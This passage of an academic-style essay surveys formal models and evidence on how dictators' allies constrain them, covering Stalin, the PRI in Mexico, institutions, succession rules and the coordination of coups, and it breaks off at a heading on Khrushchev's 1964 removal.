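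In selectorate theory, supporters can always switch to somebody else, so a ruler who cheats them is always in danger. Svolik disagrees, and in his model the ruler can cheat in a way that takes away their ability to punish him. Meng and colleagues make a similar criticism when they classify the payments in the selectorate model as pure transfers of spoils. Being in the coalition this year gives a member no leverage to stop the ruler from dropping him next year.

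Selectorate theory therefore predicts that the rulers who last longest are those who keep rewarding their supporters, while Svolik's model predicts that they are those whose supporters can no longer control them. Stalin fits Svolik's model better. The declining risk of coups is consistent with both, because under selectorate theory a ruler with a long record of rewarding supporters should also become safer.

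The Soviet Union also shows how hard it can be to identify the winning coalition. McGovern notes that Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors treat all adult Soviet citizens as the selectorate and half the members of the Communist Party as the winning coalition. But a handful of senior party figures actually chose the leader in private, and half the party could not have removed Stalin in 1935, whatever its formal rights.

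### When expulsions stop

Zinoviev and Kamenev helped to expel a rival and were later expelled themselves. Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modeled this danger, and *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik 2016) explains their model with small numerical examples. In the model, each member of a group has a fixed amount of power, and any subgroup with more power than everyone else combined can expel the others and take their share of the spoils. The remaining members cannot credibly promise not to expel one another later.

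In a ruling coalition of two, the stronger member expels the weaker. But a coalition of three with powers of 3, 4 and 5 is stable, even without a court or constitution to enforce it. The members with 3 and 4 could together expel the third, since 7 is more than 5, but the member with 3 would refuse because he would be left with someone stronger, who could then expel him. The weaker member of any other pair would refuse for the same reason.

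Suppose three members of a ruling coalition have a combined power of 12. If a fourth member with a power of 10 joins them, he is the strongest individual, but the other three will expel him. Together they are stronger than he is, and they know that their own coalition will be stable afterwards. He cannot find partners to save himself because he is stronger than any two of the others combined, so anyone who helped him would be at his mercy later.

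Gehlbach and colleagues link this example to Lavrentiy Beria, the Soviet security chief, whose colleagues arrested him in 1953, a few months after Stalin's death. If the example includes a fifth member with a power of 20, representing Stalin, nobody is expelled. The other four have a combined power of 22, enough to remove him, but Beria, the second most powerful member, would not take part because he would be the next to go without Stalin.

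In Svolik's model, more power makes a ruler safer because it lowers the chance that a coup will succeed. The four-member example contradicts this. Raising the strongest member's power from 10 to 11 does not make him safer, because the others still have 12 combined. Extra power protects him only once he is stronger than all the others together, and at 13 he can expel them all.

The models also make different assumptions about what people know. In Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model, members of the ruling coalition can all see how much power each person has and can work out every later expulsion in advance. The stronger side always wins, so coups never fail. In Svolik's model, the ruler's allies must decide whether to risk a coup based on unclear signs.

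Svolik's assumptions seem closer to the truth for Stalin's rise. If Zinoviev and Kamenev had foreseen what would follow Trotsky's defeat, they should have protected him. They seem to have underestimated how much power Stalin was gaining from his control of appointments. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model works better for 1953, when Beria's colleagues knew from years of experience what an unchecked security chief could do to them.

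### Allies who do not act as one

The 1920s also show the most serious weakness of Svolik's model, which is that it treats the ruling coalition as a single actor that has one set of interests, interprets the signs in one way and either rebels or doesn't. Stalin's colleagues disagreed about economic policy, distrusted one another and turned against him at different times. In 1924 they had enough power between them to remove him, but they did not want to act together.

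Kaire (2022), in *Can't coalesce, can't constrain*, argues that this problem is general and that allies with conflicting interests may be unable to agree on when or how to challenge a dictator, however much power they hold. Earlier research assumed that allies coordinate against a dictator more easily when he shares more power with them. If Kaire is right, a ruler can escape control without first weakening his allies.

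The earlier illustration shows how much less the ruler has to pay when his allies decide separately. Suppose that there are three equal allies, and that a coup succeeds with probability 0.85 if all three join but only 0.5 if one stays out. If they act as one, the ruler has to pay them 7 in total. If they decide separately, he can offer one of them slightly more than 2.33, that ally's third of the coup's value. A coup by the other two would then gain them nothing on average, so the ruler can give them nothing. He then pays about a third as much, although his allies are no weaker than before. He might pay even less if the three compete to be the one he chooses.

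Egorov and Sonin caution that a game between a dictator and one subordinate describes a dictatorship about as well as a game between a principal and an agent describes a large firm. The purpose of such a game is to isolate a mechanism.

Svolik's simplification of treating a ruler's allies as a single actor is defensible, because a ruler who can gradually free himself from united allies should find it easier to escape divided ones. The model is much less reliable as a guide to how long this takes. It implies that allies who control enough troops and posts can hold a ruler to the bargain until he has taken away many of those troops and posts, but Stalin's colleagues had lost much of their chance to stop him by the time they agreed that they should.

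## How secrecy undermines the bargain and which institutions help

Allies can move against a ruler too late, as Stalin's colleagues did, but they can also remove one who has done nothing wrong. A ruler usually knows much more than his allies about what the government has earned and spent. If he tells them that export revenue has collapsed and he can't pay them this year, they have no easy way to check, so even an honest ruler can look like a cheat in every bad year.

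In *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, Boix and Svolik model this problem to explain why most dictators govern with parties, legislatures or councils, even though such bodies can obstruct them.

### When allies rebel

In the model, the ruler holds a share λ (lambda) of all the power in the country and needs a share κ (kappa) of more than half to govern. Local notables hold the rest, and none of them matters much alone. The ruler recruits just enough notables to reach the threshold, so his allies together hold κ − λ.

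Suppose that the ruler holds 35% of the power and needs 60%. He recruits allies who hold 25%, which leaves 40% outside the coalition. A challenger who wins over all the outsiders still needs another 20%, and he can get it only from the ruler's allies. He therefore needs four fifths of them. Boix and Svolik call this fraction ρ∗ (rho star), and in general

ρ∗ = (2κ − 1) / (κ − λ).

Weak rulers are easier to bring down because they depend on more people. A ruler who held only 20% of the power would need allies with 40%, and half of those allies could replace him.

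Each ally has to choose a side without knowing what the others will do. If he stays loyal, he receives a benefit *b* if the ruler survives and nothing if the ruler falls. If he joins the challenger, he receives θ (theta) but suffers a punishment *r* if the rebellion fails. If everyone knew θ exactly, the outcome would often be unpredictable, because each ally would want to do whatever most of the others did. Boix and Svolik assume instead that the allies hear about the offer secretly and separately, so each has a slightly different impression of it.

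This small uncertainty is enough to make the outcome predictable. An ally who is exactly undecided doesn't know whether his impression of the offer is higher or lower than most. He therefore treats every level of support for the rebellion, from nobody to everybody, as equally likely, and concludes that it will fail with probability ρ∗. Loyalty is then worth ρ∗*b* to him on average, and rebellion is worth θ − ρ∗*r*. He is indifferent when the offer equals

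θ∗ = ρ∗(*b* + *r*).

A rebellion succeeds if the challenger offers more than this cut-off and fails if he offers less. The paper's full formula has an extra term that approaches zero as the allies' impressions become more alike.

Suppose that ρ∗ = 0.8, the punishment *r* is 1, and the challenger's offer is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2. If the ruler pays *b* = 1, the cut-off is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and a rebellion has a 20% chance of success. If he pays nothing, the cut-off falls to 0.8 and the chance rises to 60%. Punishment can replace payment in this model, because doubling *r* to 2 would bring the chance back to 20% even if he paid nobody.

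The percentages depend on the odd assumption that an ally who joins a failed rebellion still receives θ, less the punishment, perhaps because he becomes second in command of an opposition in exile. If he received only the punishment, the cut-off in the example would be 8 when the ruler pays and 4 when he doesn't, so no offer between 0 and 2 would tempt anyone. Pay and punishment would still deter rebellion, but the percentages aren't estimates of how often real allies rebel.

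### Bad years that look like cheating

In the full model, this situation repeats every year. There are spoils to divide in a normal year and none in a crisis, but only the ruler knows which kind of year it is. His allies see only what he pays them, so when they receive nothing, they cannot tell whether there were no spoils or he kept their share.

To deter a ruler from claiming a crisis every year, his allies have to consider backing a challenger whenever he fails to pay them. If a real crisis occurs one year in five and unpaid allies have a 60% chance of bringing him down, an honest ruler has a 12% chance of losing office each year and about a 72% chance over ten years. His allies lose too, because they risk punishment for moving against a ruler who had not cheated them.

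Both sides would therefore gain from a council that regularly reviewed revenue and spending. Boix and Svolik assume that the allies learn from the council exactly how much there is to share. This removes the 12% yearly risk to an honest ruler, because the allies can stay loyal through a real crisis and rebel only if the ruler withholds money they know exists or stops following the council's rules.

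The council also makes the ruler's position more valuable, which gives him a little more reason not to endanger it by cheating. In the example, allies with 25% of the power receive 25% of the spoils. Without a council, the ruler keeps the bargain if income next year is worth at least 43% as much to him as income this year. With a council, 41% is enough. On these numbers, nearly all the benefit comes from preventing mistaken rebellions.

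Fixed procedures can help even when a council never sees the accounts. Kim and Sudduth give the example of China under Deng Xiaoping. The Politburo's standing committee began meeting weekly in the 1980s, and from 1987 the full Politburo met monthly. The party leader had to report on the standing committee's work to the Politburo, and on the Politburo's work to the larger Central Committee. If a leader stops calling meetings on such a schedule, his colleagues can easily notice the warning. Scholars writing in 2008 and 2010 credited these reforms with preventing any one person from accumulating power. Xi Jinping took over in 2012, and in 2018 China's legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency.

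The assumption that a council reveals the truth is strong, because a ruler who controls the finance ministry can lie to a committee as well as to an individual. It is more plausible when several allies run their own ministries and can compare figures.

### Why institutions need a credible threat behind them

Allies gain little from catching the ruler cheating if they cannot punish him. Suppose that harsher punishment cuts the chance of unpaid allies overthrowing him from 60% to 20%. Without a council, he will then keep the bargain only if he values next year's income at least 69% as much as this year's. With a council, the threshold is 68%. The weaker threat raises the threshold by about 26 percentage points, while the council lowers it by only one or two.

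The threat can also disappear. If the ruler's share of power rises from 35% to 41%, everyone else combined holds 59%, just short of the 60% needed to govern. He still needs allies, but they can no longer form a government without him. Boix and Svolik limit their model to rulers below that point.

They use Stalin's Politburo as an example of an institution losing its purpose in this way. Its formal rules hardly changed after the purges of 1936–38, but Stalin now made the important decisions with four to eight colleagues of his choosing. The group met informally, often late at night, and kept no record of its decisions. Between 1950 and 1952, when Stalin's health was failing and he was often away from Moscow, the same group met without him about 40 times a year and set up committees with agendas and clear membership rules.

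Boix and Svolik conclude that Stalin's excessive power had made the Politburo useless, since regular procedure returned as soon as his power weakened. Procedure may instead have returned because his colleagues needed meetings to run the country while he was away. Either way, they had working procedures again when he died, and the leadership was able to settle later disputes, including those of 1957 and 1964, by voting.

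### Mexico under the PRI

For a century after independence in 1821, Mexico had no reliable way of changing presidents peacefully. More than 50 presidents held office in the first four decades, or about one every nine months. The revolution that ended Porfirio Díaz's long rule in 1911 left rival military chiefs in control of different parts of the country. In 1920 an insurrection toppled President Carranza, who had backed a civilian to succeed him. In 1923 about half the army joined a revolt against President Obregón's choice of successor, Plutarco Elías Calles.

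After an assassin killed Obregón, who was about to return to the presidency, no general was strong enough to seize it alone. Calles barred the top generals from running for president and in 1929 persuaded the main parties to merge into one, which later became the Institutional Revolutionary Party, or PRI. About a quarter of the army rebelled and was quickly defeated. From 1934 until the party lost the presidency in 2000, Mexico had a new president every six years and no coups.

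This fits Boix and Svolik's view that institutions take hold when power is fairly evenly spread. Whether better information kept the peace is less clear. Magaloni (2008), in *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, emphasises the ban on re-election. An ambitious minister knew the presidency would be vacant within six years, so he had good reason to wait instead of plotting.

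The system even relied on some secrecy. Sharman (2023) explains in *Coup Risk and Designated Successors in Autocracies* that each outgoing president chose his successor from the cabinet but made it look as if three or four ministers were under consideration. He told the party as late as possible, so the losers had no time to organise. Ministers who had known for years that they would never be president might well have rebelled.

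### A career instead of a favour

Magaloni describes a problem that better accounts would not solve. A ruler has little reason to reward an ally who is not plotting, because that ally poses no threat. If the ally secretly builds a following, the ruler has to take him seriously, but by then the ally may be strong enough to prefer seizing power to any payment. Loyal allies therefore have an incentive to become a threat.

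Her solution is for the ruler to let a party control nominations to legislative seats, governorships and cabinet posts. An ally can then expect a series of better jobs over many years. The ruler can still purge people, but if he does it often, his allies will stop expecting those jobs.

Suppose, using invented numbers, an official has an even chance each year of holding a post worth 1, and values each year at 90% of the one before. His prospects from next year onwards are worth 4.5. If there is also a 20% chance each year that the ruler will scrap the party, they are worth only about 1.3. A plot worth 2 on average would then tempt him, but not if he trusted the party to last.

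Regimes built around parties last longer than military regimes. In Magaloni's data for 1950–2000, half of military regimes were gone within five years. It took about 30 years for half of single-party regimes to end, and about 20 for regimes like Mexico's, where a dominant party allowed others to compete. The article's table of yearly changes suggests a narrower gap. Each year, about 10% of military regimes and 5% of single-party regimes became another type of regime. At constant rates, half of the military regimes would be gone after about six years and half of the single-party regimes after about 14. The ranking looks reliable, but the size of the party's advantage doesn't. These figures also leave out palace coups, because the regime survives them.

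### Legislatures and the survival of rulers

Boix and Svolik tested their model on legislatures in dictatorships since 1950. They expected rulers who were strong relative to their allies to be less likely to have a legislature. Nobody can measure that strength directly, so they used three proxies.

Where a country exports a single product, the ruler can control most of the economy with few allies. Such countries, if they had no legislature, had about a 1 in 28 chance of gaining one in a given year, compared with about 1 in 8 for countries with varied exports. The end of the Cold War, which deprived many dictators of superpower backing, raised the chance in single-product countries from 3.6% to 6.9% and made existing legislatures more likely to survive. Dependence on oil exports had no significant effect, which counts against the theory because oil is about as easy for a ruler to control as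 any source of income.

The Cold War finding also has a competing explanation. Magaloni notes that international donors began to promote democracy in the 1990s, and many autocrats adopted elections to get aid. A ruler who opened a legislature in 1992 might therefore have done so out of weakness or to get aid.

Rulers with legislatures stayed in office for 8.5 years on average, and those without for 6.1. After Boix and Svolik adjusted for other differences between countries, rulers with legislatures faced roughly one-eighth the risk of a coup at any given time. That difference seems too large for the legislature alone to explain. Rulers who came to power through a coup or civil war tended to abolish their legislatures, and many of them were probably in greater danger to begin with.

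Recessions provide a more direct test of the monitoring argument, because that is when an honest ruler most needs to prove that he has nothing to share. Recessions did raise the risk of coups, and legislatures seemed to soften the effect, but these results were only marginally statistically significant. The evidence that rulers with legislatures face fewer coups is therefore much stronger than the evidence that better information explains the difference.

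### Parties and the two kinds of coup

If institutions work by reassuring the ruler's allies, they should prevent palace coups but do little to stop officers who want to overthrow the whole ruling group. Kim and Sudduth tested this on 118 autocracies between 1946 and 2010. In a given year, the chance of an attempted palace coup was 3.9% without a party that supported the regime and 1.9% with one. Legislatures had a similar effect. These estimates control for income, growth, population, the ruler's military background and the time since the last coup.

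Neither parties nor legislatures had a statistically significant effect on regime-change coups. Kim and Sudduth argue that this is because these institutions cannot give outsiders what they want. A minister who suspects the ruler of cheating can raise the matter in the party's executive committee, but a captain who wants to abolish the monarchy will get no help from the king's parliament and may resent its members' privileges.

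The type of institution mattered a great deal. The table, calculated from Kim and Sudduth's estimates, gives the change in the yearly odds of a coup attempt for each type, compared with having no such institution.

| Institution | Palace coups | Regime-change coups |
|---|---|---|
| Party whose executive committee is independent of the ruler | −74% | −20% |
| Party that rubber-stamps his decisions | −36% | −18% |
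| Legislature without opposition parties | −59% | −2% |
| Legislature with opposition parties | −24% | +13% |

None of the effects on regime-change coups are statistically distinguishable from zero, and neither is the effect of a legislature with opposition parties on palace coups. The gap between independent and rubber-stamp parties fits Boix and Svolik's model. But an independent committee is probably also a sign that the ruler's allies are strong, and the data cannot separate the committee's effect from the effect of their strength.

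The claim that institutions make no real difference to regime-change coups is less secure. Kim and Sudduth formally tested whether the effect was negligible, but they counted an effect as meaningful only if it removed about 80% of these attempts. The effect of a party that halved them would still have counted as negligible. Their main estimate for parties is compatible with anything from a 45% fall in the odds of an attempt to a 20% rise. The data show that parties do more to prevent palace coups than regime-change coups, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

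### Posts that carry real power

Parties and legislatures are too common to explain much of the difference between stable and unstable autocracies. Meng reports in *Constraining Dictatorship* that autocrats had a ruling party 87% of the time and a legislature 85% of the time from 1946 to 2008. Many of these bodies existed in name only, and almost half of the parties in what scholars call dominant-party regimes did not outlast their founder's time in power.

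Meng compares Tanzania and Guinea, which looked much alike after independence. Each had a socialist founding president, a single party, a legislature that met regularly and elections on schedule. In Tanzania, Julius Nyerere kept the important cabinet posts filled and rarely changed his vice president, and the constitution came to include term limits and an order of succession. He retired in 1985, and his party still governs.

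In Guinea, Ahmed Sékou Touré left the posts of prime minister and defence minister empty for more than half his time in office. He replaced the defence ministers he did appoint within three years on average. Guinea's constitution had no clear succession procedure. After Sékou Touré died in 1984, the army took over before a successor was chosen, then dissolved the ruling party and the legislature.

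Meng argues that institutions, like promises, restrain a ruler only if they shift real power to someone else. A minister who keeps his post for years becomes an obvious person for other allies to rally around. In *Accessing the State*, Meng uses a two-period model to show why a weak ruler might allow this even though it seems foolish.

Suppose there are spoils worth 1 this year and 1 next year, and fighting destroys a tenth of them. The allies currently have an 80% chance of winning a fight, so rebellion is worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.44 to them. The ruler can offer them all of this year's spoils, which is 1, but he can't credibly promise more next year than their strength will then force him to give. If they expect to have a 45% chance of winning next year, he will have to give them 0.45 × 0.9, or about 0.41. Loyalty is therefore worth about 1.41 in total, so they rebel even if he offers them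 all of this year's spoils.

If the ruler now appoints allies to posts that raise their average chance of winning next year from 45% to 50%, loyalty becomes worth 1.45 and they stay. Giving up some of his power keeps him in office, but it solves the commitment problem only if the posts are hard to take back. A new minister is easier to remove because he has had no time to build a following.

### Succession rules and the problem of strong rulers

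A vice president who is also the legal successor holds a powerful post and has a reason to be patient. Frantz and Stein (2017), in *Countering Coups*, find that dictators with institutionalised succession rules face fewer coup attempts. They argue that the rules give some ambitious allies more to gain by waiting than by plotting, which makes it harder for the others to assemble a conspiracy.

But the heir also has a motive to seize power early, because he can then govern for longer and the ruler may replace him if he waits. Once an heir is named, every other ambitious minister also knows that he has been passed over. Sharman therefore argues that only rulers who are already safe can risk designating a successor. If so, the ruler's strength may explain both the succession rule and the absence of coups, and the rule itself may do very little to prevent them.

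To test this, Sharman estimated the risk of a successful coup for each country and year from 23 variables, using a machine-learning model that combines 1,000 decision trees. He then compared different years within each of 102 countries between 1961 and 2006. When the estimated risk was 10 percentage points higher, a country was 3.8 to 5.5 points less likely to have a vice president. This is a noticeable difference, since only about 20% of the yearly observations had one.

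It is weaker evidence about what rulers were thinking. El Salvador's estimated coup risk rose from almost nothing in 1975 to 45% in 1980, and its vice presidency was vacant for nearly all of 1980. But the junta that took power in October 1979 had suspended the office. New juntas often suspend constitutions, so the vacancy may have resulted from the 1979 coup rather than from fear of another. Coup risk alone also accounted for only about 1% of the variation within countries over time.

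Sharman's result contradicts a simple reading of Meng's model, in which rulers hand out powerful posts when they are weak. Both could be right if rulers make such concessions when they take office and avoid them in later emergencies, but neither study tests this.

Frantz and Stein tried to solve the problem with instrumental variables, a method that requires a factor that influences whether a ruler has succession rules but affects coups only through those rules. Such a factor is hard to find, because most of what makes a ruler accept an heir also affects how safe he is.

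Kim and Sudduth have a better answer for parties. A generally strong ruler should be safe from both kinds of coup, but parties were associated with significantly fewer attempts only for palace coups. The pattern also held when they compared country-years with similar income, growth and other measured characteristics, and when they compared the same country at different times. General strength is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result. It remains possible that allies who already trust one another are both better at building parties and less inclined to launch palace coups.

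The history of Zimbabwe's vice presidency supports both Sharman's and Meng's arguments. Robert Mugabe created the office in 1987, when he was at the height of his power and had just absorbed the main opposition party. He added a second vice presidency in 1990 and gave it to that party's former leaders, which a less secure ruler might not have risked. For years he played possible successors against each other. In 2017 he dismissed Vice President Emmerson Mnangagwa to clear the way for his wife, Grace. The army sided with Mnangagwa, who soon replaced Mugabe as president.

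## How plotters coordinate and why plots fail

A defence minister who wants to depose the ruler cannot safely ask the interior minister whether he agrees. The interior minister may report the conversation out of loyalty, or because he suspects the ruler arranged it to test him. Allies of the ruler who would all prefer someone else can therefore keep quiet for years, each believing he is almost alone. Even if they know one another's opinions, none of them wants to join a plot that the rest then abandon.

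### Backing the winner

Suppose a garrison commander learns of a coup in the capital and has to choose a side. The table uses invented numbers to show how well he does in each case.

| | Coup succeeds | Coup fails |
|---|---|---|
| He joins the coup | 2 | −10 |
| He stays loyal | −4 | 0 |

If the coup succeeds with probability *p*, joining is worth 2*p* − 10(1 − *p*) to him on average, and staying loyal is worth −4*p*. He does better by joining only if *p* is above 0.625.

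His opinion of the ruler doesn't affect that threshold unless he thinks his own garrison could decide the outcome. Otherwise, even if he hates the ruler so much that a successful coup would be worth another 5 to him, he gets that 5 if the coup succeeds, whichever side he took.

Suppose ten commanders face this choice. If they all expect the coup to succeed, they join it and it succeeds. The same commanders, with the same troops and opinions, stay loyal if they all expect it to fail, and then it fails.

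Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that real coups are coordination games, in which each person wants to do what he expects the others to do. Boix and Svolik's rebellion cut-off comes from a similar game, but the allies in their model hear about the challenger's offer separately and in secret. Singh focuses more on what happens once plotters can address everyone at once.

Plotters seize radio and television stations so that commanders hear that the army has taken over and know that other commanders have heard it too. Singh calls this technique "making a fact", according to Sutton's (2016) review of *Seizing Power*. The plotters bluff senior officers into believing that most of the army has already joined, and the claim becomes true if enough of them act on it.

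In an interview for On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook*, Singh advised plotters to say in their broadcast that they have already succeeded. A general who shows his face is more convincing than an anonymous statement, because people assume he would not take that risk unless he expected to win. The government can use the same method. Singh credits King Juan Carlos with defeating Spain's 1981 coup by denouncing it on television in his military uniform.

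A ruler who survives one coup attempt may be safer afterwards. In the model in *Coordination, Learning, and Coups* (Little 2017), every officer learns from the failed attempt that the regime is fairly strong, and knows that the other officers have learned it too. Each may then stay loyal, however unhappy he becomes, because he expects nobody else to rebel.

### Rank and success

Singh spent 300 hours talking to participants in ten coup attempts in Ghana. Orbach (2017) reports in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* that most of the officers told Singh their political beliefs had little to do with the side they chose. They said they backed the likely winner out of self-interest and a sense of responsibility for their soldiers. Their account helps explain why so few coups involve much fighting, though officers may prefer to remember their choices this way.

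The book examines seven of the Ghanaian attempts closely and groups them by the rank of the plotters.

| Plotters' rank | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1975: the ruler, Ignatius Acheampong, concentrates power | Succeeded |
| Top | 1978: the ruling council replaces Acheampong with his deputy | Succeeded |
| Middle | 1967: officers try to overthrow the military government | Failed |
| Middle | 1972: Acheampong overthrows the elected government | Succeeded |
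| Bottom | May 1979: Flight Lieutenant Jerry Rawlings leads a mutiny | Failed |
| Bottom | June 1979: soldiers free Rawlings and overthrow the military government | Succeeded |
| Bottom | 1981: Rawlings overthrows the elected government | Succeeded |

The 1978 case is a palace coup in the strict sense, but the 1975 case is a self-coup. Beth Rabinowitz, in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, doubts that the 1975 case belongs in the book.

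Low-ranking plotters did about as well as anyone else in these seven cases, but seven cases are too few to show how much rank matters. Singh's evidence that it does matter comes from 471 attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2000. Hale (2018), in *The Turkish Military in Politics, and the Attempted Coup of 15-16 July*, gives the success rates as almost 70% for generals, just over 40% for majors and colonels, and under 30% for junior officers and enlisted men. Albrecht and colleagues found a similar gap when they sorted plotters by political position instead of rank.

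Singh attributes the gap to credibility. Generals can use their connections and authority to control what other officers hear, so their coup can look finished before anyone has time to oppose it. A captain usually has to use violence to get attention, and violence suggests that he lacks support.

### Whether force decides

In an older view, which Orbach associates with Edward Luttwak's *Coup d'État*, a coup is a small battle that the faster, better-organised and stronger side wins. Singh objects that both sides want to govern the country afterwards, so neither wants a civil war, and the side that seems to be losing usually flees or surrenders.

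His best case is the August 1991 coup attempt against Gorbachev. The plotters had the support of the top military command and far more force than their main opponent, Boris Yeltsin. But Yeltsin's side persuaded the public and much of the army that the plotters were elderly men whom nobody was following. The plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey, and called off an attack on the parliament building at the last moment.

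The statistical evidence is less decisive. Sutton points out that it rests on two correlations, with plotters' rank and with the outcomes of earlier coups, and that higher-ranking plotters may simply command more troops. The same difficulty arises in Hale's account of Turkey in February 1962. Colonel Talat Aydemir had the support of crucial units in Ankara and at one point seemed ready to take the presidential complex, but he backed down because the chief of the general staff and most of the armed forces opposed him. He may have realised that other officers expected him to lose, or he may have counted the troops on each side.

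Some plotters fail even when they control the broadcasts. In Ghana in 1967, the plotters created enough confusion to discourage senior officers from resisting, but loyal mid-ranking officers then arrested them. Rabinowitz reasonably concludes that loyalty mattered more than messaging in this case. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters occupied the state broadcaster, but President Erdoğan reached the public through a phone call to another channel, and crowds surrounded the tanks.

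Singh blamed the Turkish plotters for leaving that channel on air and for making a newsreader deliver an anonymous statement. These are plausible mistakes, but he identified them after the coup had failed. In a stricter test, people would rate plotters' broadcasts without knowing how each coup ended.

Orbach's main objection is that people's political beliefs affect what they expect others to do. When German officers tried to overthrow Hitler in July 1944, they told colleagues that the whole army was with them. Few believed them once it emerged that Hitler had survived their bomb, because everyone assumed ordinary soldiers would not act against him while he lived. In Japan in 1936, some senior generals sympathised with a revolt by junior officers until the emperor ordered the army to crush it. Orbach also notes that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from one country.

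Singh argues convincingly that the side with more force can lose if people expect it to lose. He goes too far in dismissing ideology, because people use it, along with the number of troops on each side, to guess how others will behave.

### What protests tell the elite

Popular protests can also help a ruler's allies coordinate a coup. *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat* (Casper and Tyson 2014) models a country in which each citizen and each member of the elite knows only a little about how strong the ruler is. A large protest combines what many citizens know, and each member of the elite sees it and knows that the others have seen it.

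In this model, a minister reacts more strongly to the protest than he would if he learned only about the ruler from it, because he also learns what his colleagues are now thinking. The effect should be greatest where the media are free to report on protests. Casper and Tyson find that protests raise the risk of a coup more in such countries, although countries with free media differ from others in many ways.

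Johnson and Thyne, in *Squeaky Wheels and Troop Loyalty*, studied 403 coup attempts in 150 countries between 1951 and 2005. According to Peace Science Digest's *How Domestic Protests Influence Coups*, they found that protests near the capital raised the likelihood of a coup attempt by nearly 250%, while protests elsewhere raised it only slightly. Nonviolent protests raised it by nearly 75% and violent ones by 13%. Their explanations include that protests make it easier for plotters to coordinate, suggest that the government has lost its legitimacy, and may make foreign governments less likely to punish plotters who remove an unpopular ruler. Dahl and colleagues found that the link between protests and coup attempts faded in the 1990s, so an average over 1951–2005 probably overstates the link today.

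Marginal Revolution's *Are military coups based on popular opinion?* (2016) quotes Singh as seeing no evidence that public opinion affects coups at all. The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because officers can ignore an opinion poll much more easily than a crowd outside the palace. A poll may show that most people dislike military rule, but it gives officers no clear moment to act and little reason to expect that others will. In Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, a political scientist concedes that she was wrong to use such polls to argue that another coup in Lesotho was unlikely.

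Crowds can also hurt the plotters. *Media Freedom in the Shadow of a Coup* models a ruler who could be overthrown by citizens or by his own allies. Citizens who learn from a free press that he is bad may try to bring him down, but those who learn that he is good may protest to restore him if his allies depose him. The ruler therefore weighs the threat of a revolt against the threat of a coup when deciding how much freedom to allow the media, and he allows more when citizens are pessimistic about him.

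### Leaving resistance to someone else

The commander in Singh's game is more willing to act when he expects others to act. An ally who wants to stop a ruler's power grab may instead free-ride. If he thinks a colleague will object, he can keep quiet and still benefit.

Suppose that any one ally can stop a power grab by objecting. Stopping it is worth 10 to every ally, and objecting costs the objector 3. A lone ally will certainly object, because he gains 7. With *n* allies, suppose each keeps quiet with probability *q*. Keeping quiet is worth 10(1 − *q*ⁿ⁻¹), since it pays off unless all the others keep quiet too. An ally is indifferent when this equals 7, so in equilibrium

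*q*ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.3.

The chance that nobody objects is *q*ⁿ, which is 9% with two allies, 22% with five and 26% with ten. Ten allies are more powerful as a group than two, since any one of them could stop the ruler alone, but the ruler is more likely to meet no objection.

An article published in 2026 applies this reasoning to dictatorships. Most research holds that rulers gather power when their allies are weak, but this does not explain how Suharto subordinated a powerful Indonesian army, or how Vladimir Putin neutralised the oligarchs and security officials who surrounded him at first. The article argues that even a strong coalition can let a ruler seize power if it has many members, because each leaves the resistance to the others. Kaire's earlier argument was that allies with conflicting interests cannot agree on how to challenge a ruler, but free-riding can stop even allies who agree completely.

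The evidence comes from 2,515 yearly observations of autocracies since 1946. The statistical models use attempted palace coups as a sign of resistance and separate attempts by the military from those by party officials. The military attempted fewer palace coups where the party was stronger, and party officials attempted fewer where the military was stronger.

The model predicts that at least one military attempt is more likely than not when the party has little power, and that the probability falls almost to zero when the party is strong. The higher figure cannot be an ordinary yearly risk, because Kim and Sudduth found attempted palace coups in only about 4% of years even where there was no party. It probably applies to regimes whose elites are already unhappy, which the model is meant to separate from those whose elites are content.

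That separation matters because military attempts would also become rarer if strong parties simply reassured the ruler's allies, as Kim and Sudduth argue. Coup datasets can't be used to directly distinguish satisfied officers from those waiting for the party to act, because neither group attempts a coup.

A second test deals with this better. Coups are harder for armies that rely heavily on armoured vehicles, because tanks are slow, conspicuous and awkward in cities. If party officials had been counting on the generals to act, they should attempt coups more often when the generals are less able to. An increase of one standard deviation in mechanisation was associated with a 12% rise in the likelihood of a coup attempt by party officials. This fits free-riding, although, according to the article, allies may also hold back because they fear that a rival faction will side with the ruler.

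Neither test measures whether rulers gained more power when coalitions were larger, and both compare the party with the military rather than counting the people involved. The article accepts that sharing power restrains rulers on average, but adds that the same amount of power may restrain a ruler less if it is spread among many people who can each wait for someone else to act. This seems plausible, but there is still little evidence for it.

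A ruler's allies can face a free-rider problem at one moment and a coordination problem at another. In Shadmehr's model of protest, free-riding dominates when a movement's goal is modest, and coordination dominates when the goal is to topple the regime. If the same holds inside a ruling coalition, each minister would leave it to the others to object to a suspicious appointment. Once only a coup could stop the ruler, each would wait to see whether enough of the others would join.

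### Khrushchev in June 1957

The Soviet leadership tried twice to remove Nikita Khrushchev, the Communist Party's first secretary. On 18 June 1957, his opponents demanded his removal at a meeting of the Presidium, then the name of the Politburo. Georgy Malenkov, Vyacheslav Molotov and Lazar Kaganovich, who had all been close to Stalin, led the attack. Seven of the eleven full members were against Khrushchev.

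Khrushchev refused to leave, insisting that only the Central Committee, the body of about 130 full members that had elected him, could remove him. The party's rules supported him, and many committee members were regional party secretaries who owed their careers to him. His opponents controlled the Presidium but not the people who could have enforced its decision. The defence minister, Marshal Georgy Zhukov, brought committee members to Moscow in military aircraft, and the head of the KGB, the security service, also backed Khrushchev. Members already in the city went to the Kremlin and demanded that the Presidium hear them.

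The Central Committee met for a week, starting on 22 June. Once it was clear that Khrushchev would win, most of the seven began to recant, as Singh's theory would predict. The committee expelled Malenkov, Molotov and Kaganovich from the Presidium and from the Central Committee itself, and only Molotov declined to vote for the resolution. Khrushchev then gave all three minor posts far from Moscow. The published resolution named only them and one junior ally, so the public did not learn that most of the Presidium had wanted Khrushchev out.

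### Khrushchev in October 1964

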